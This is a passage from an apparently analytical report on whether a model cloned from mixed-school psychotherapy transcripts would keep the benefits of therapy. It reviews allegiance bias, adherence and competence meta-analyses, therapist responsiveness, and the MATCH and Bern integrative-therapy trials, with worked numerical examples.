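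The evidence is also weighted toward CBT. *Comparative effectiveness of short-term psychodynamic psychotherapy and cognitive behavioral therapy* describes a network meta-analysis of 331 depression trials, of which 211 examined CBT and 21 examined psychodynamic therapy. Many therapies look equal to CBT partly because few trials have compared them with it.

#### Researchers who favour one treatment

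Many researchers who compare treatments helped develop one of them or prefer it, a bias known as allegiance. They may train its therapists better or test a weaker version of the rival treatment. In the studies that Schünemann and colleagues examined, most researchers showed no allegiance to the humanistic treatment, and only about half of the humanistic treatments met the criteria for a serious therapy.

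Researchers' allegiance to a therapy can make a difference between treatments look larger than it is. In a 1990 review of depression treatments that Sanders discusses, cognitive and behavioural therapies outperformed other talking therapies by 0.27 to 0.47, but the difference disappeared once the reviewers accounted for allegiance. In Sanders' data, the gap between treatments on the main symptoms was about 0.05 larger for each extra point of difference in allegiance, on a scale that reached five. That analysis ignored which treatment did better, so it can't confirm that the favoured one did.

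Schünemann and colleagues found a smaller effect of allegiance than they expected. Allegiance made no significant difference to symptoms at the end of treatment. At follow-up, the humanistic therapies trailed by 0.37 in studies with allegiance against them and by 0.16 in the other studies. Allegiance therefore weakens the case for specific treatments, but it doesn't explain all the differences.

#### Equal results can have different causes

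Even if two therapies were equally effective, they might work in different ways, a possibility Sanders calls "many roads to Rome". One could reduce panic by teaching patients that a racing heart is harmless, and the other by resolving the conflict at home that sets off the attacks.

Two therapies could also have the same overall recovery rate but help different people. For example, 80% of one kind of patient and 40% of another might recover with the first therapy, with the rates reversed for the second. A trial with equal numbers of each kind would show a 60% recovery rate for both therapies, even though giving each patient the therapy more likely to help them would raise the rate to 80%.

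If one therapy did better, that would not prove that its distinctive techniques were responsible either. It might have been better at delivering the common factors, for instance by giving patients a more convincing explanation. To settle the question, researchers need to measure what changes during treatment. Lutz and colleagues conclude that no school has yet demonstrated a clear causal path from its proposed mechanism to recovery.

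Wampold agrees about the limits of the 1997 study. In *The Old World*, a reply to commentaries on it, Wampold denies ever claiming that equal outcomes prove that the common factors are responsible. Wampold's argument for common factors rests on several lines of evidence taken together, including research on relationships, therapists and placebos.

### What a blend keeps and what it dilutes

If most of the benefit of therapy comes from what the schools share, a model trained on pooled transcripts should keep much of it. Empathy, encouragement and questions about the patient's week appear in transcripts from every school, so the model would learn them whichever therapist it was copying. Switching schools between replies would do little harm to these shared elements.

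But some of the common factors would be lost with that kind of switching. Wampold considers a coherent, believable treatment essential, and regards relating well to a patient without one as no better than following a manual without any skill with people. A patient can judge whether a treatment is coherent only over several exchanges or sessions, so a stepwise mixture could be warm in every reply and still fail to give the patient a treatment to believe in. The common-factors view therefore gives a reason to care about coherence, even though it implies that which coherent treatment the patient gets matters little.

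Specific techniques are more easily lost in pooled training because they are rare. Suppose eight schools contribute equally to an archive, and therapists use their own school's signature techniques for 15% of interventions and those of each other school for 3%. Any one school's techniques then make up 4.5% of the pool. A model that samples from the whole pool would use them about that often, less than a third as often as the school's own therapists do. If the model instead always chose the most common response to a situation, a technique would disappear unless it was the most common response to at least one situation. A model that inferred the school from the conversation and kept to it would avoid most of this dilution.

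Invented numbers can illustrate how much dilution might reduce the benefit of therapy. Suppose two schools each improve patients' symptoms by 0.8 standard deviations, with 0.6 from shared factors and 0.2 from the school's own technique. A blend uses each technique half as much.

- If half the amount gives half the benefit, the two techniques add 0.1 each and the blend also reaches 0.8.
- If a technique works only when the therapist carries it through, both contributions are lost and the blend reaches 0.6.

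Trials that compare only the pure treatments would find them equal in both cases, so their results can't tell a developer which case applies.

Now suppose that only one school's technique helps with a certain disorder and that it adds 0.4. The pure treatments achieve 1.0 and 0.6, and a blend with half as much of the technique achieves 0.8 at best, which matches the average of the two pure treatments but falls short of the better one. Exposure for anxiety disorders is the most likely real example, and the low-dose exposure results suggest that the amount matters.

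Because therapists differ in their results, a developer could select demonstrations by therapist instead of by school. If therapists account for 5% of the variation in outcomes, training only on the better half would raise the demonstrators' average outcome by 0.18, slightly more than CBT's average lead over other therapies. But the developer would have to identify the better half from their patients' results. With 19 patients per therapist, half the variation in those results would be chance, which would reduce the gain to about 0.13. The model might not achieve all of that gain, since a transcript leaves out the therapist's tone of voice, timing and expression.

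## Do patients do worse when a therapist departs from the method?

Adult patients recover, on average, about as well when their therapists follow a treatment loosely as when they follow it closely. This finding may not apply to a policy that mixes methods step by step, because therapists often have a reason for departing from a method, whereas such a policy may do so at random.

### How raters score a session

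Besides adherence, raters can score competence, which is how skilfully a therapist delivers the prescribed techniques. Integrity covers adherence, competence and how clearly the treatment differs from others. *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes* (Power, Noble and colleagues, 2022) describes the best way to measure them. Two or more trained raters score a random sample of recorded sessions from different stages of treatment, using a validated scale with a detailed manual. In the studies reviewed, raters scored about a third of the sessions on average.

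One such scale lists 20 techniques, each scored from 0 (not at all characteristic of the session) to 6 (extremely characteristic). Ten are typical of psychodynamic and interpersonal therapy, such as discussing the relationship between patient and therapist, and ten are typical of CBT, such as suggesting homework. Owen and Hilsenroth (2014), in *Treatment Adherence*, used it at a psychodynamic training clinic, where sessions averaged about 34 out of 60 for psychodynamic techniques and 11 for CBT. Many scales list only the techniques that the treatment prescribes, so therapists can use techniques from another school without lowering their score.

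No single session contains everything in a manual, so Bergvall, Linde and colleagues (2024), in *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care*, counted only the two highest-scoring conceptual, behavioural and cognitive techniques in each recorded session. They measured competence separately, in a role-play with a person trained to act as a patient. A role-play gives every therapist a similar patient, so nobody looks skilled merely because their patient was easy to treat.

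None of these ratings directly measures coherence. A therapist who combines two schools under a clear plan could score poorly on integrity for both. A stepwise mixture might use enough of the prescribed techniques to score well on adherence, even if its plan changed with every reply.

### What the meta-analyses found

*Therapist adherence/competence and treatment outcome* (Webb, DeRubeis and Barber, 2010) combined results from 36 studies. The average correlation with outcome was 0.02 for adherence and 0.07 for competence, and neither differed significantly from zero. Results varied across studies more than chance would explain, so the method may still matter for some treatments or patients.

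Research on young people gives a slightly different answer. Collyer, Eisler and Woolgar (2019), in *Systematic literature review and meta-analysis*, found a correlation of 0.096 between adherence and outcome across 29 results (95% interval 0.058 to 0.134). The correlation with outcome was 0.026 for competence, based on nine results, and 0.06 for a combined score of adherence and competence, based on five. Neither was significant. The adherence result is also fragile, since Collyer and colleagues calculated that moderate publication bias would reduce it to 0.07 and severe bias could turn it negative.

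Power and colleagues updated the evidence on adults with 62 studies. They separated ordinary analyses from hierarchical ones, which account for the fact that patients of the same therapist tend to have similar results. In an ordinary analysis, a therapist who is both technically skilled and good with people can make technique look more important than it is.

| Rating | Correlation in ordinary analyses | Correlation in hierarchical analyses |
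|---|---|---|
| Adherence | 0.06 (−0.03 to 0.16), 37 samples | 0.04 (−0.18 to 0.25), 8 samples |
| Competence | 0.17 (0.07 to 0.26), 32 samples | 0.03 (−0.15 to 0.21), 7 samples |
| Integrity | 0.15 (0.06 to 0.23), 4 samples | 0.23 (0.01 to 0.43), 3 samples |

To put these correlations in perspective, suppose adherence and improvement both follow bell curves. A patient whose therapist is above average for adherence then has an above-average outcome with probability

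½ + arcsin(r)/π

where r is the correlation. This gives 50.6% for Webb and colleagues' figure of 0.02 and 53.1% for Collyer and colleagues' 0.096. For the highest figure in the table, 0.23, it gives 57.4%.

The competence result depends on the type of analysis. The two intervals overlap, so the lower hierarchical figure may be due to chance. Much of the apparent benefit of competence may also come from the therapist as a person. The alliance is another possible explanation for that benefit, because only 12% of the samples controlled for it, and Webb and colleagues had found larger competence correlations in studies that did not.

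Integrity is the rating most relevant to blending, because mixing schools makes a treatment less distinct from others. The positive correlations give only limited support for keeping to one method, since they rest on seven effect sizes and the studies did not all measure the same thing. Some checked whether therapists could be told apart from those giving a specific rival treatment. Others counted behaviour that the method rules out, regardless of which school it came from. Others combined adherence with competence and called the result integrity, without measuring difference from other treatments. The interval for the hierarchical result also only just excludes zero, and Power and colleagues rate the quality of that evidence as low.

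### Studies that looked at mixing more directly

The best-known evidence for keeping to one method comes from a 1985 study by Luborsky and colleagues, which tested whether psychotherapy helped opiate-dependent patients already receiving drug counselling. Nine therapists delivered CBT, supportive-expressive therapy (a psychodynamic treatment), or drug counselling alone. The researchers measured the "purity" of each treatment, meaning how much the therapist used its techniques rather than those of the other two. Purity had an average correlation of 0.44 with outcome.

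A comparison of only nine therapists can't establish much. If each therapist counted as one data point, a correlation of 0.44 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.32 to 0.85. Purity also went with better outcomes within each therapist's own caseload. This finding is more informative because a therapist's general ability can't explain why the same therapist did better with patients who received purer treatment.

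The patients themselves might explain this correlation, though. A therapist can easily follow the plan with a patient who turns up and does the exercises, and such a patient may also be more likely to recover. In the same study, an early measure of the alliance correlated more strongly with outcome, at 0.65, and moderately with purity. Patients who got on well with their therapist may have made a purer treatment possible.

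Owen and Hilsenroth found that some variation in the use of psychodynamic technique within a treatment was associated with better outcomes. They studied 70 patients of 28 trainees practising psychodynamic therapy. Raters scored the use of technique in the third session, the ninth and one near the end. The researchers then fitted a line through each patient's scores over time and measured how far the scores strayed from it. This variation explained about 10% of the differences in outcome after they accounted for differences between therapists. The average amount of psychodynamic technique did not significantly predict outcome.

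The variation they interpret as flexibility is a crude measure of it. Each line is fitted to only three points, so the variation around it mostly reflects how far the middle score is from a line between the other two. A therapist whose scores rose steadily from 20 to 35 to 50 would count as hardly varying, while one with scores of 30, 45 and 30 would count as highly variable. The study also left out patients who stopped before the ninth session.

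More importantly for a blended policy, the scores measured how much psychodynamic technique a therapist used, not whether the therapist switched to another school, and CBT techniques stayed rare throughout. The result therefore supports varying how much a therapist uses one method as treatment goes on, which a policy could do without blending methods.

Whether a technique suits the therapist's orientation may also matter. McAleavey, Castonguay and Xiao (2014) examined 328 sessions in which 11 trainees treated 26 clients. Behavioural and person-centred techniques were unrelated to clients' ratings of the session, whatever the therapist's orientation. The results for psychodynamic, cognitive and process-experiential techniques (the last work directly with emotions) depended on the orientation of the therapist or supervisor. The study measured session quality, not recovery, and 11 trainees are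 too few to support a general rule.

The largest study of ordinary mixing found little effect in either direction. van Alebeek, D'Errico and colleagues (2026), in *What works for whom in outpatient cognitive-behavioral therapy*, asked 1,050 patients and their 161 CBT therapists which techniques the therapists had used. The questionnaire covered several schools. The researchers then tested whether techniques from two schools worked better or worse in combination. In its simplest form, such a test predicts improvement as

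b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₁x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of two kinds of technique. If b₃ is positive, each makes the other more effective, and if it is negative, they get in each other's way. For most pairs, van Alebeek and colleagues found neither, although a few combinations seemed to help. The best predictor of improvement was a set of person-centred techniques, especially exploring what experiences meant to the patient, even though the therapists practised CBT.

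If b₃ is zero, the benefits of the two techniques add up, as in the earlier example where a blend did as well as the pure treatments. That would be reassuring when a policy is trained on experts who all do about equally well.

However, the questionnaire recorded which techniques therapists used, not when or why they used them, so a carefully planned course of therapy and an unplanned one could have had the same totals. All the therapists had also trained in CBT, and they presumably chose techniques they thought would suit each patient. The study is good evidence that therapists can borrow from other schools without doing general harm, but it didn't test random borrowing.

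### Therapists adjust to the patient

A technique can help every patient who receives it and still not correlate with recovery. Stiles, Honos-Webb and Surko (1998), in *Responsiveness in Psychotherapy*, explain this by contrasting responsive behaviour, which changes as the situation develops, with "ballistic" behaviour, which continues on its original course. If therapists correctly give each patient as much of a technique as that patient needs, giving any of them more would not help. The amounts will differ between patients, but those differences won't predict who recovers.

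The correlation can even be negative. Stiles and colleagues imagine that depressed people with the worst self-image need the most work on it but remain the hardest to help. To use invented numbers for a similar case, suppose every session of exposure adds one point of improvement for any patient with panic disorder. Patients with mild panic get two sessions and improve by 10 points, 8 of which they would have gained without exposure. Patients with severe panic get six sessions but improve by only 6 points, because they would not have improved at all without exposure. Comparing the two groups would suggest that each extra session reduced improvement by one point.

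In general, if improvement equals a constant plus βx + γs, where x is the amount of the technique and s is severity, the slope that researchers observe is

β + γλ

where λ is how much severity rises with each extra unit of the technique. In the example, β is 1, γ is −8 and λ is ¼, so the observed slope is 1 − 2 = −1.

In a study of a treatment meant to strengthen people's motivation to stop using drugs, Imel, Baer and colleagues (2011) found that clients' motivation at the start of a session and their drug use during treatment consistently predicted how closely the therapist followed the method and how competently. This is direct evidence that therapists' adherence and competence scores depend partly on the patient.

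Therapists also adjust within manualised treatments. Stiles and colleagues describe a depression study in which therapists used more emotional and relationship-focused interventions with patients who became overinvolved with other people. In CBT, they used more cognitive and behavioural interventions with patients who kept their distance. Both kinds of patient did about equally well. Manuals often encourage such adjustment. For example, a standard cognitive therapy manual tells therapists to fit their approach to the patient and to expect some trial and error.

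Experiments don't necessarily avoid the problem. In one set of studies that Stiles and colleagues discuss, researchers instructed interviewers to use four contrasting styles with mothers of children referred for treatment. The interviews produced very similar amounts of information and feeling across the four styles, because both the interviewers and the mothers adapted. For instance, an interviewer told to ask fewer questions may leave longer silences, which give the other person more time to talk.

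This argument may also explain why competence has sometimes predicted outcome when adherence has not. Raters count a technique towards adherence whether or not it suited the moment, but they usually consider whether it did when they score competence. The explanation is hard to refute, as Stiles and colleagues accept, because responsiveness can produce a positive correlation between technique and outcome, a negative one or none. Their argument removes a reason to think technique is unimportant without providing evidence that it matters.

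#### When a policy copies the amounts but not the reasons

A cloned policy can reproduce how often therapists use a technique without reproducing the judgement behind it. Suppose half of patients need two sessions of exposure, half need six, and therapists always give the right number. If a patient who needs n sessions and receives x loses (x − n)² points of benefit, these therapists' patients lose none.

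Suppose a policy has learned exactly how often the therapists give two sessions and how often they give six, but can't tell which patients need more. It gives two or six at random. Half its patients get the right number, while the rest are four sessions off and lose 16 points, for an average loss of 8. A policy that gave everyone four sessions would always be two sessions off, so its average loss would be 4.

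The same ratio holds for any distribution of needs. Random copying loses 2·Var(n) on average and giving everyone the average amount loses Var(n), so averaging the experts does less damage than sampling from them faithfully. This advantage depends on large errors being disproportionately harmful. If the loss were proportional to the gap, both policies would lose 2 on average.

Raters who only counted exposure sessions would find that the random policy used as many as the therapists did and varied the number as much from patient to patient. This variation would look like the therapists' flexibility but would lack its benefit. The policy could avoid this loss if the transcript contained the signs the therapists were responding to and the policy learned to use them.

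A therapist can be responsive without mixing schools. Stiles and colleagues point out that therapists can adapt a pure treatment by choosing which of its techniques to use and when. Therapists can also follow an explicit rule for leaving a method. A programme described by the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy trained CBT therapists to switch to motivational interviewing when a patient resisted. A policy trained on transcripts of such therapists' sessions could learn when to switch, because the patient's resistance would often appear in the text.

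### Trial therapists mostly follow the manual

Few therapists in supervised trials ignore the method, so researchers can't detect the effect of ignoring it. In *Adherence, Competence, and Alliance as Predictors of Long-term Outcomes*, a study of CBT for anxious young people, every therapist's average score was above the 3.0 minimum for adequate adherence and competence, and average adherence ranged from 3.83 to 5.43.

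A narrow range weakens correlations. Suppose adherence and outcome have a correlation of r among all therapists, and a trial includes therapists whose adherence varies only u times as much. The correlation in the trial is then approximately

ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If r is 0.3 and u is ½, this is about 0.16. Imperfect ratings weaken the correlation further. If 60% of the variation in scores reflects real differences in adherence, the observed correlation falls to about 0.12. The samples that Power and colleagues reviewed averaged 90 patients, and a study of that size would detect a correlation of 0.12 only about one time in five.

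Combining many studies increases the sample size, but it doesn't widen the range of therapist behavior within those studies. Power and colleagues therefore suspect that the true correlations are larger in routine care, where fewer people check what therapists do.

Bergvall and colleagues studied two Swedish outpatient clinics and found that neither adherence to CBT nor competence in it predicted how much patients improved. But the study had only 85 patients, and the clinics already encouraged therapists to use standard protocols. About three-quarters of the therapists passed the threshold for competence, so the sample contained few who were doing CBT badly.

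Results for the most and least competent therapists may be more informative than the overall trend. *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes* describes an earlier study of CBT that found no steady relationship between competence and outcome, but the most competent 10% of therapists had the best results and the least competent 10% had the worst.

A treatment that switches between two very different schools from step to step could fall well outside the range that trials have tested. The near-zero correlations come mostly from comparing therapists who followed a manual well with therapists who followed it very well, so they don't show what would happen if half the exercises came from another treatment. The study by van Alebeek and colleagues is more relevant because it took place in ordinary practice, although its therapists had all trained in CBT.

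### Improvement changes the sessions that follow

Recovery can affect adherence too. For example, a manual may call for harder exposure exercises once the patient has managed the easier ones. Patients who improve early will reach the harder exercises, so their later sessions will look more like the manual. Adherence in those sessions would then correlate with recovery even if the harder exercises added nothing.

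The opposite can also happen. A patient who has recovered by the tenth session may spend it talking about a new job, and a rater would give the therapist a low score for following the method even though the treatment succeeded. If some patients follow one pattern and some the other, the two could cancel out and leave a correlation near zero.

In the adult meta-analysis, Power and colleagues used the rating closest to the end of therapy when a study had rated adherence or competence at several points. By then, much of the patient's improvement or deterioration may already have happened. Some of the correlations may therefore partly measure how the patient's progress affected the therapist.

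The same objection applies to Luborsky and colleagues' purity result. If therapists departed from their method when patients were doing badly, purity would correlate with recovery even if the departures did no harm. In some cases, the departure might have prevented a worse result.

Anyone evaluating a blended policy would face this problem too. The model may use a wider variety of techniques when a patient reports bad news, because the therapists in its training data did. Comparing its transcripts would then make mixing look harmful even if it wasn't. A better test would check whether the amount of mixing early in treatment predicts later improvement, after accounting for how patients were already doing. Randomly assigning patients to a mixed or a single method would be better still.

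### A moderate amount may work best

Correlations measure how well a straight line fits, so they can miss a relationship that rises and then falls. Suppose patients improve by 4 points when adherence is 20%, by 8 points when it is 50% and by 4 points when it is 80%. If each level is equally common, the correlation is zero, even though patients improve twice as much at 50% adherence as at the other two levels.

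Barber and colleagues (2006) found a curve of this kind among 95 people receiving drug counselling for cocaine dependence. Patients who had a weaker alliance with their counsellor did better if the counsellor followed the method moderately than if the counsellor followed it very closely or hardly at all. Adherence made almost no difference when the alliance was strong. A counsellor who departs too far from the method may leave out something essential, and one who never departs from it may fail to respond to the individual patient.

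Collyer and colleagues cite a study in which patients with low motivation did worse when therapists followed the method more closely, while adherence made no difference among motivated patients. They also describe a study of group counselling for young people in which some prescribed techniques were associated with improvement, but another, challenging the young person, was associated with more aggression and worse schoolwork. A single adherence score would combine the helpful and harmful techniques and could miss both effects.

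If patients do best at moderate adherence, a policy that occasionally departs from its main method might do better than a strict one. The kind of mixture would also matter, even at the same average adherence. In the invented example, a whole-course mixture that gave half its patients 20% adherence and the other half 80% would improve everyone by 4 points, while a policy that gave every patient 50% would improve them by 8. This assumes, as before, that an occasional departure helps equally whether or not there was a reason for it.

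Another possibility is that patients need a minimum amount of a method, after which more of it makes little difference. Collyer and colleagues mention a review that put this threshold at around 60% to 80% of what a programme prescribes. Suppose a course of therapy contains ten exercises, and a stepwise mixture draws each one independently from one of two schools. With equal weights, 75% of courses would have at least six exercises from the same school, but only 11% would have at least eight. If 80% of the archive came from one school, the figures would be 97% and 68%. More patients would therefore get enough of one treatment from an uneven archive than from an even one. With an even archive, whether most patients got enough would depend on where in that range the threshold lay.

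## What happens when therapies are combined on purpose?

In some trials, patients who received a planned combination of treatments improved faster than patients in ordinary care, and in others they did no better. The therapists in these trials had a rule or theory for deciding when to use each technique, but a stepwise mixture has none.

### Eclectic and integrative practice

An eclectic therapist takes techniques from several schools without a theory that joins them, while an integrative therapist combines them under a stated theory or rule. Zarbo and colleagues add that when a patient improves after a technique, an eclectic therapist doesn't necessarily ask why it worked, but an integrative therapist looks for an explanation that could guide the treatment of other patients.

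Some integrative therapists build one new theory out of several old ones, and others concentrate on the common factors. In assimilative integration, the therapist works mainly from one school and borrows from others when a patient needs it.

In practice, the line between eclectic and integrative therapy is blurred. Krupnik (2019), in *Bayesian Approach to Psychotherapy Integration*, points out that the field has no commonly accepted strategy for integration, and that new elements are sometimes added to a therapy by trial and error and explained by theory afterwards. Behan describes a study of 22 integrative therapists who began with one school, found that it didn't cover all their clients' problems, and formed a personal theory from several schools. Some of these theories were only implicit, so a model trained on those therapists' transcripts would have to infer the theory from their choices.

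A selection rule can turn a mixture into a plan. Let h be everything that has happened in the course so far, and let r(h) be the method that the rule prescribes at that point. A therapist who follows the rule has the policy

π(a | h) = πⱼ(a | h), where j = r(h)

A stepwise mixture picks the method for each session at random, but it can still use each method as often as a therapist who chooses deliberately. Suppose a therapist spends sessions 5 to 7 of a 12-session depression treatment on a child's disruptive behaviour, because the behaviour is getting in the way. A stepwise mixture that picked a behaviour session a quarter of the time would also average three per course, but those three sessions would be 5, 6 and 7 in only about one course in 850.

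### How MATCH chooses the next technique

The Modular Approach to Therapy for Children, or MATCH, deliberately combines three older treatments for children with anxiety, depression or disruptive behaviour: CBT for anxiety, CBT for depression, and a programme that teaches parents how to respond to disruptive behaviour. Each older treatment has a manual that sets the order of sessions. MATCH divides the treatments into 33 free-standing modules, such as calming oneself or changing negative thoughts (Weisz, Chorpita and colleagues, 2012, *Testing Standard and Modular Designs for Psychotherapy*).

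A flowchart for each problem shows the default order of modules and when to depart from it. For anxiety, the core module is "practicing", where the child gradually faces feared situations. If the child isn't motivated to practise, the therapist can add modules on praise and rewards. If disruptive behaviour interferes with treatment for depression, the therapist can use the behaviour modules to help the parents manage it, then return to treating the depression.

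The therapist picks the starting problem using diagnoses, questionnaires and the family's own ranking of its worst problems. If weekly ratings show that the child is responding poorly, the protocol allows the therapist to jump ahead, leave out a procedure that doesn't suit the child, or work on two problems at once (Chorpita, Weisz and colleagues, 2013, *Long-Term Outcomes for the Child STEPs Randomized Effectiveness Trial*). In the trial, therapists worked out these changes with members of the research team.

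### Faster improvement in the first trial

Weisz and colleagues randomly assigned 84 clinicians at ten outpatient services in Massachusetts and Hawaii to use either MATCH, the three standard manuals, or their usual methods. The clinicians treated 174 children aged 7 to 13, who had an average of 2.7 diagnoses. Every week, interviewers phoned each child and the parents for ratings, without knowing which treatment the child was getting.

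| | MATCH | Standard manuals | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated one-year fall in problem score (0–24) | 4.8 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Estimated one-year fall in severity of the family's top problems (0–10) | 3.7 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Average number of diagnoses after treatment | 1.23 | 1.54 | 1.86 |
| Average length of treatment | 210 days | 196 days | 275 days |

Children improved significantly faster on both weekly measures with MATCH than with the standard manuals or usual care. The standard manuals did no better than usual care. After treatment, children in the MATCH group had significantly fewer diagnoses than those in usual care, but the standard-manual group did not differ significantly from either. Parents' ratings favoured MATCH over usual care more clearly than the children's own ratings, which showed no significant difference between the two.

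The one-year figures come from a model in which the score changes by b · ln t after t days, where b is the slope. For MATCH, b was −0.813 and ln 365 is 5.9, which gives the fall of 4.8 points. The weekly ratings tracked change during treatment, which lasted about seven months on average for MATCH, so for many children the one-year figures are extrapolations.

Weisz and colleagues report that MATCH's advantage on the problem score was 0.59 over usual care and 0.71 over the standard manuals. These figures are differences divided by the variation in children's rates of improvement, so they aren't on the same scale as CBT's average lead of 0.15 over other therapies. MATCH's lead over usual care was 2.0 points, or roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations of the scores in an earlier clinical sample.

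Recordings confirmed that the three groups received different treatment. In the MATCH group, 83% of session content fitted the MATCH protocol, and in the standard group, 93% fitted the manuals. Only 8% of usual care content came from either. Half of the children in the MATCH group received procedures for more than one type of problem, compared with 2% in the standard group.

Only 13% of MATCH sessions drew on more than one of the three original treatments. A stepwise mixture, which picks each technique at random from the three treatments with equal probability, would combine treatments in 96% of sessions if each session used four techniques. When MATCH therapists changed treatments, they therefore mostly did so between sessions, and a child usually spent a whole session on one kind of problem.

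MATCH kept its advantage over usual care, but its advantage over the standard manuals became less certain. Chorpita and colleagues followed the children for two years with longer questionnaires, on which a standard deviation is 10 points. Total problem scores fell by an estimated 14.8 points with MATCH, 12.3 with the standard manuals and 10.4 with usual care. Only the difference between MATCH and usual care was significant. The groups did not differ significantly in how well the children coped with daily life or how much they used other mental health services. In every group, about 85% of the improvement came in the first year.

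### Later trials with better usual care

In *Effect of Clinician Training in the Modular Approach to Therapy for Children*, Merry, Hopkins and colleagues (2020) tested MATCH in New Zealand's public mental health services. They randomly assigned 65 clinicians to MATCH training or to continue with usual care, and 206 young people aged 7 to 14 to MATCH or usual care. By then, MATCH also covered problems related to trauma.

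The training changed what clinicians did. Techniques with research support made up 80% of session content in the MATCH group and 57% in usual care. On a competence scale from 0 to 4, MATCH clinicians averaged 2.30 and usual-care clinicians averaged 1.75. MATCH clinicians were also more satisfied with the treatment they had given.

The young people improved about equally in both groups. Parents' ratings of their problems fell by an estimated 6.12 points over a year with MATCH and 6.17 with usual care, a standardised difference of 0.00 (95% interval −0.27 to 0.28). The young people's own ratings fell by 4.35 points with MATCH and 4.32 with usual care. The MATCH group attended more sessions, 13.4 on average compared with 10.7.

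Merry and colleagues suggest that usual care in New Zealand was already good enough to do as well as MATCH. They compare the results with those of other trials, including one in California and a 2019 trial by Weisz and colleagues.

| Trial | Supported techniques in usual care | Did patients do better with MATCH? |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts and Hawaii, 2012 | 8% | Yes |
| California, 2017 | 7–8% | Yes |
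| Weisz and colleagues, 2019 | 27% | No |
| New Zealand, 2020 | 57% | No |

MATCH did better than usual care only where usual care contained few supported techniques. Four trials are weak evidence for this pattern, because if two of the four had succeeded at random, there would be a one-in-six chance that they were the two with the fewest supported techniques in usual care. The 2019 trial is also a partial exception to the idea that clinicians need to use a lot of these techniques. Supported techniques made up 27% of usual care in that trial, compared with 67% of MATCH, and patients in both groups did equally well.

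The New Zealand result is relevant to blending because the two groups' techniques overlapped so much. In the first trial, clinicians in usual care mostly used other techniques, so the comparison tested the techniques and the flowchart together. In New Zealand, usual-care clinicians also used mostly research-supported techniques, but they had no MATCH flowchart for choosing the next one, and they did just as well. The flowchart may add little to an experienced clinician's own judgement, but a model might not reproduce that judgement.

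### What else could explain MATCH's success

MATCH clinicians in the first trial had six days of training and weekly consultations with the project's supervisors. Those in usual care had neither, so this support could explain some of the difference between the groups. It can't explain why MATCH did better than the standard manuals, because clinicians in those two groups trained together and had weekly consultations. In New Zealand, MATCH clinicians again received extra training and consultation, but their patients did no better.

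The comparison with the standard manuals may have favoured MATCH. In a commentary on the trial, *Modular psychotherapy improves problems in youth with anxiety, depression or conduct disorder*, Asarnow and Hughes (2012) argue that learning three separate manuals is difficult and may have made treatment less personal and less effective. They also point out that MATCH depended on information technology, supervision and quality checks, which take organisational resources and may make it less feasible elsewhere.

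MATCH may also have helped by treating more problems. The average child had nearly three diagnoses, but clinicians with the standard manuals could start a second manual only after finishing the first, and they almost never used techniques for two kinds of problem with the same child. A MATCH clinician could treat a child's anxiety and then the same child's disruptive behaviour, which could lower a total problem score even if combining the treatments made neither one more effective. Weisz and colleagues suggest this explanation.

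The consultations in both groups drew on the children's weekly ratings, but MATCH clinicians had much more freedom to act on them. If a child got worse in week four, a clinician with a fixed manual could do little except deliver the week-five session. The results may therefore show the value of responding to feedback rather than of combining treatments.

Money is another possible source of bias, since three of the developers who worked on the first trial, including Weisz and Chorpita, stood to earn income from a later version of the manual. But Weisz also led the 2019 trial, which found no clinical advantage.

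Even without these problems, the MATCH trials would not show what happens when therapies from rival schools are combined. Two of the original treatments are forms of CBT, and the third is a behavioural programme for parents. All three teach skills and set practice at home, and they mostly address different problems. A child who learns to face feared situations while their parents learn to set consequences isn't getting conflicting explanations of the same symptom.

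### Adding humanistic techniques to CBT in Bern

A trial at the University of Bern came closer to combining schools. The researchers started with Psychological Therapy, a mainly cognitive-behavioural approach that therapists in Bern have developed since the late 1970s. They added parts of emotion-focused therapy, a humanistic treatment that helps patients understand and change painful emotions.

Psychological Therapy already has a theory for choosing among techniques. Babl, grosse Holtforth and colleagues (2016), in *Psychotherapy integration under scrutiny*, describe four general ways in which therapy can help:

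- It can clarify what lies behind a problem.
- It can draw on the patient's strengths.
- It can bring the problem to life in the session.
- It can teach the patient to master it.

CBT is strongest at teaching mastery, while psychodynamic and client-centred therapies mostly offer clarification. A therapist in Bern first works out what explains the patient's problems, then chooses techniques to fit that patient's needs.

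Caspar and Berger (2024), in *Four Versions of Transtheoretical Stances, and the Bernese View*, model the therapist's action as having to satisfy several constraints at once. For example, an exercise might have to address the patient's fear, use the patient's strengths and protect the working relationship. The therapist who demonstrated such an exercise would have chosen it to fit their earlier work with their own patient. Even if a stepwise mixture copied the exercise perfectly, it might not fit what another therapist's method had led a patient to expect.

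Emotion-focused therapy also has rules for timing. Therapists watch for "markers", signs that a patient has a particular difficulty with emotion and is ready to work on it. A patient who harshly criticizes themselves may alternate between two chairs, speaking for a different side of the conflict in each. A patient with unfinished business with an important person imagines that person in an empty chair and speaks to them. A model trained on transcripts could learn only the markers that appear in the patient's words.

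Therapists learned these two techniques, along with empathy and a method of attending to bodily feelings, in eight days of training and in supervision about every two weeks. Patients received about 25 sessions. The comparison group also received Psychological Therapy with additions, but these came from research on how people regulate their own behaviour. Heer (2022), in *«Nichts ist so beständig wie der Wandel»*, explains that the researchers made these additions to control for unspecific treatment effects. Otherwise, any benefit in the emotion-focused group might have come from extra training or from therapists' enthusiasm for something new.

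*The impact of integrating emotion focused components into psychological therapy* (Caspar, Berger and colleagues, 2023) reports results for 104 patients with anxiety, depression or adjustment disorders (strong reactions to a stressful change). The researchers expected greater and deeper change in the emotion-focused group, especially after treatment ended, but they found no significant differences between the groups, including in symptoms a year after treatment.

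The trial could easily have missed a modest difference. The researchers recruited 104 of the 130 patients they had planned for. If those patients were evenly split, a simple comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.55 standard deviations, but about a 17% chance of detecting one of 0.2. Patients were assigned at random, but the 38 therapists chose which group to join, so differences between the therapists could have hidden or reduced an effect.

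Caspar and colleagues offer several explanations. Psychological Therapy may already work so well that it is hard to improve, or the training may have been too short to make a difference. The therapists may also have become better at working with emotions but lost some of that benefit because they had difficulty fitting in the new techniques. The protocol had described a similar concern, that the additions might take time and attention away from older techniques that worked.

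Both groups received additions to Psychological Therapy, so the trial can't show whether either set of additions made the therapy better or worse than it is alone. It also gives no sign that the emotion-focused techniques did more good or harm than the alternative additions.

### Combining exposure and calming techniques

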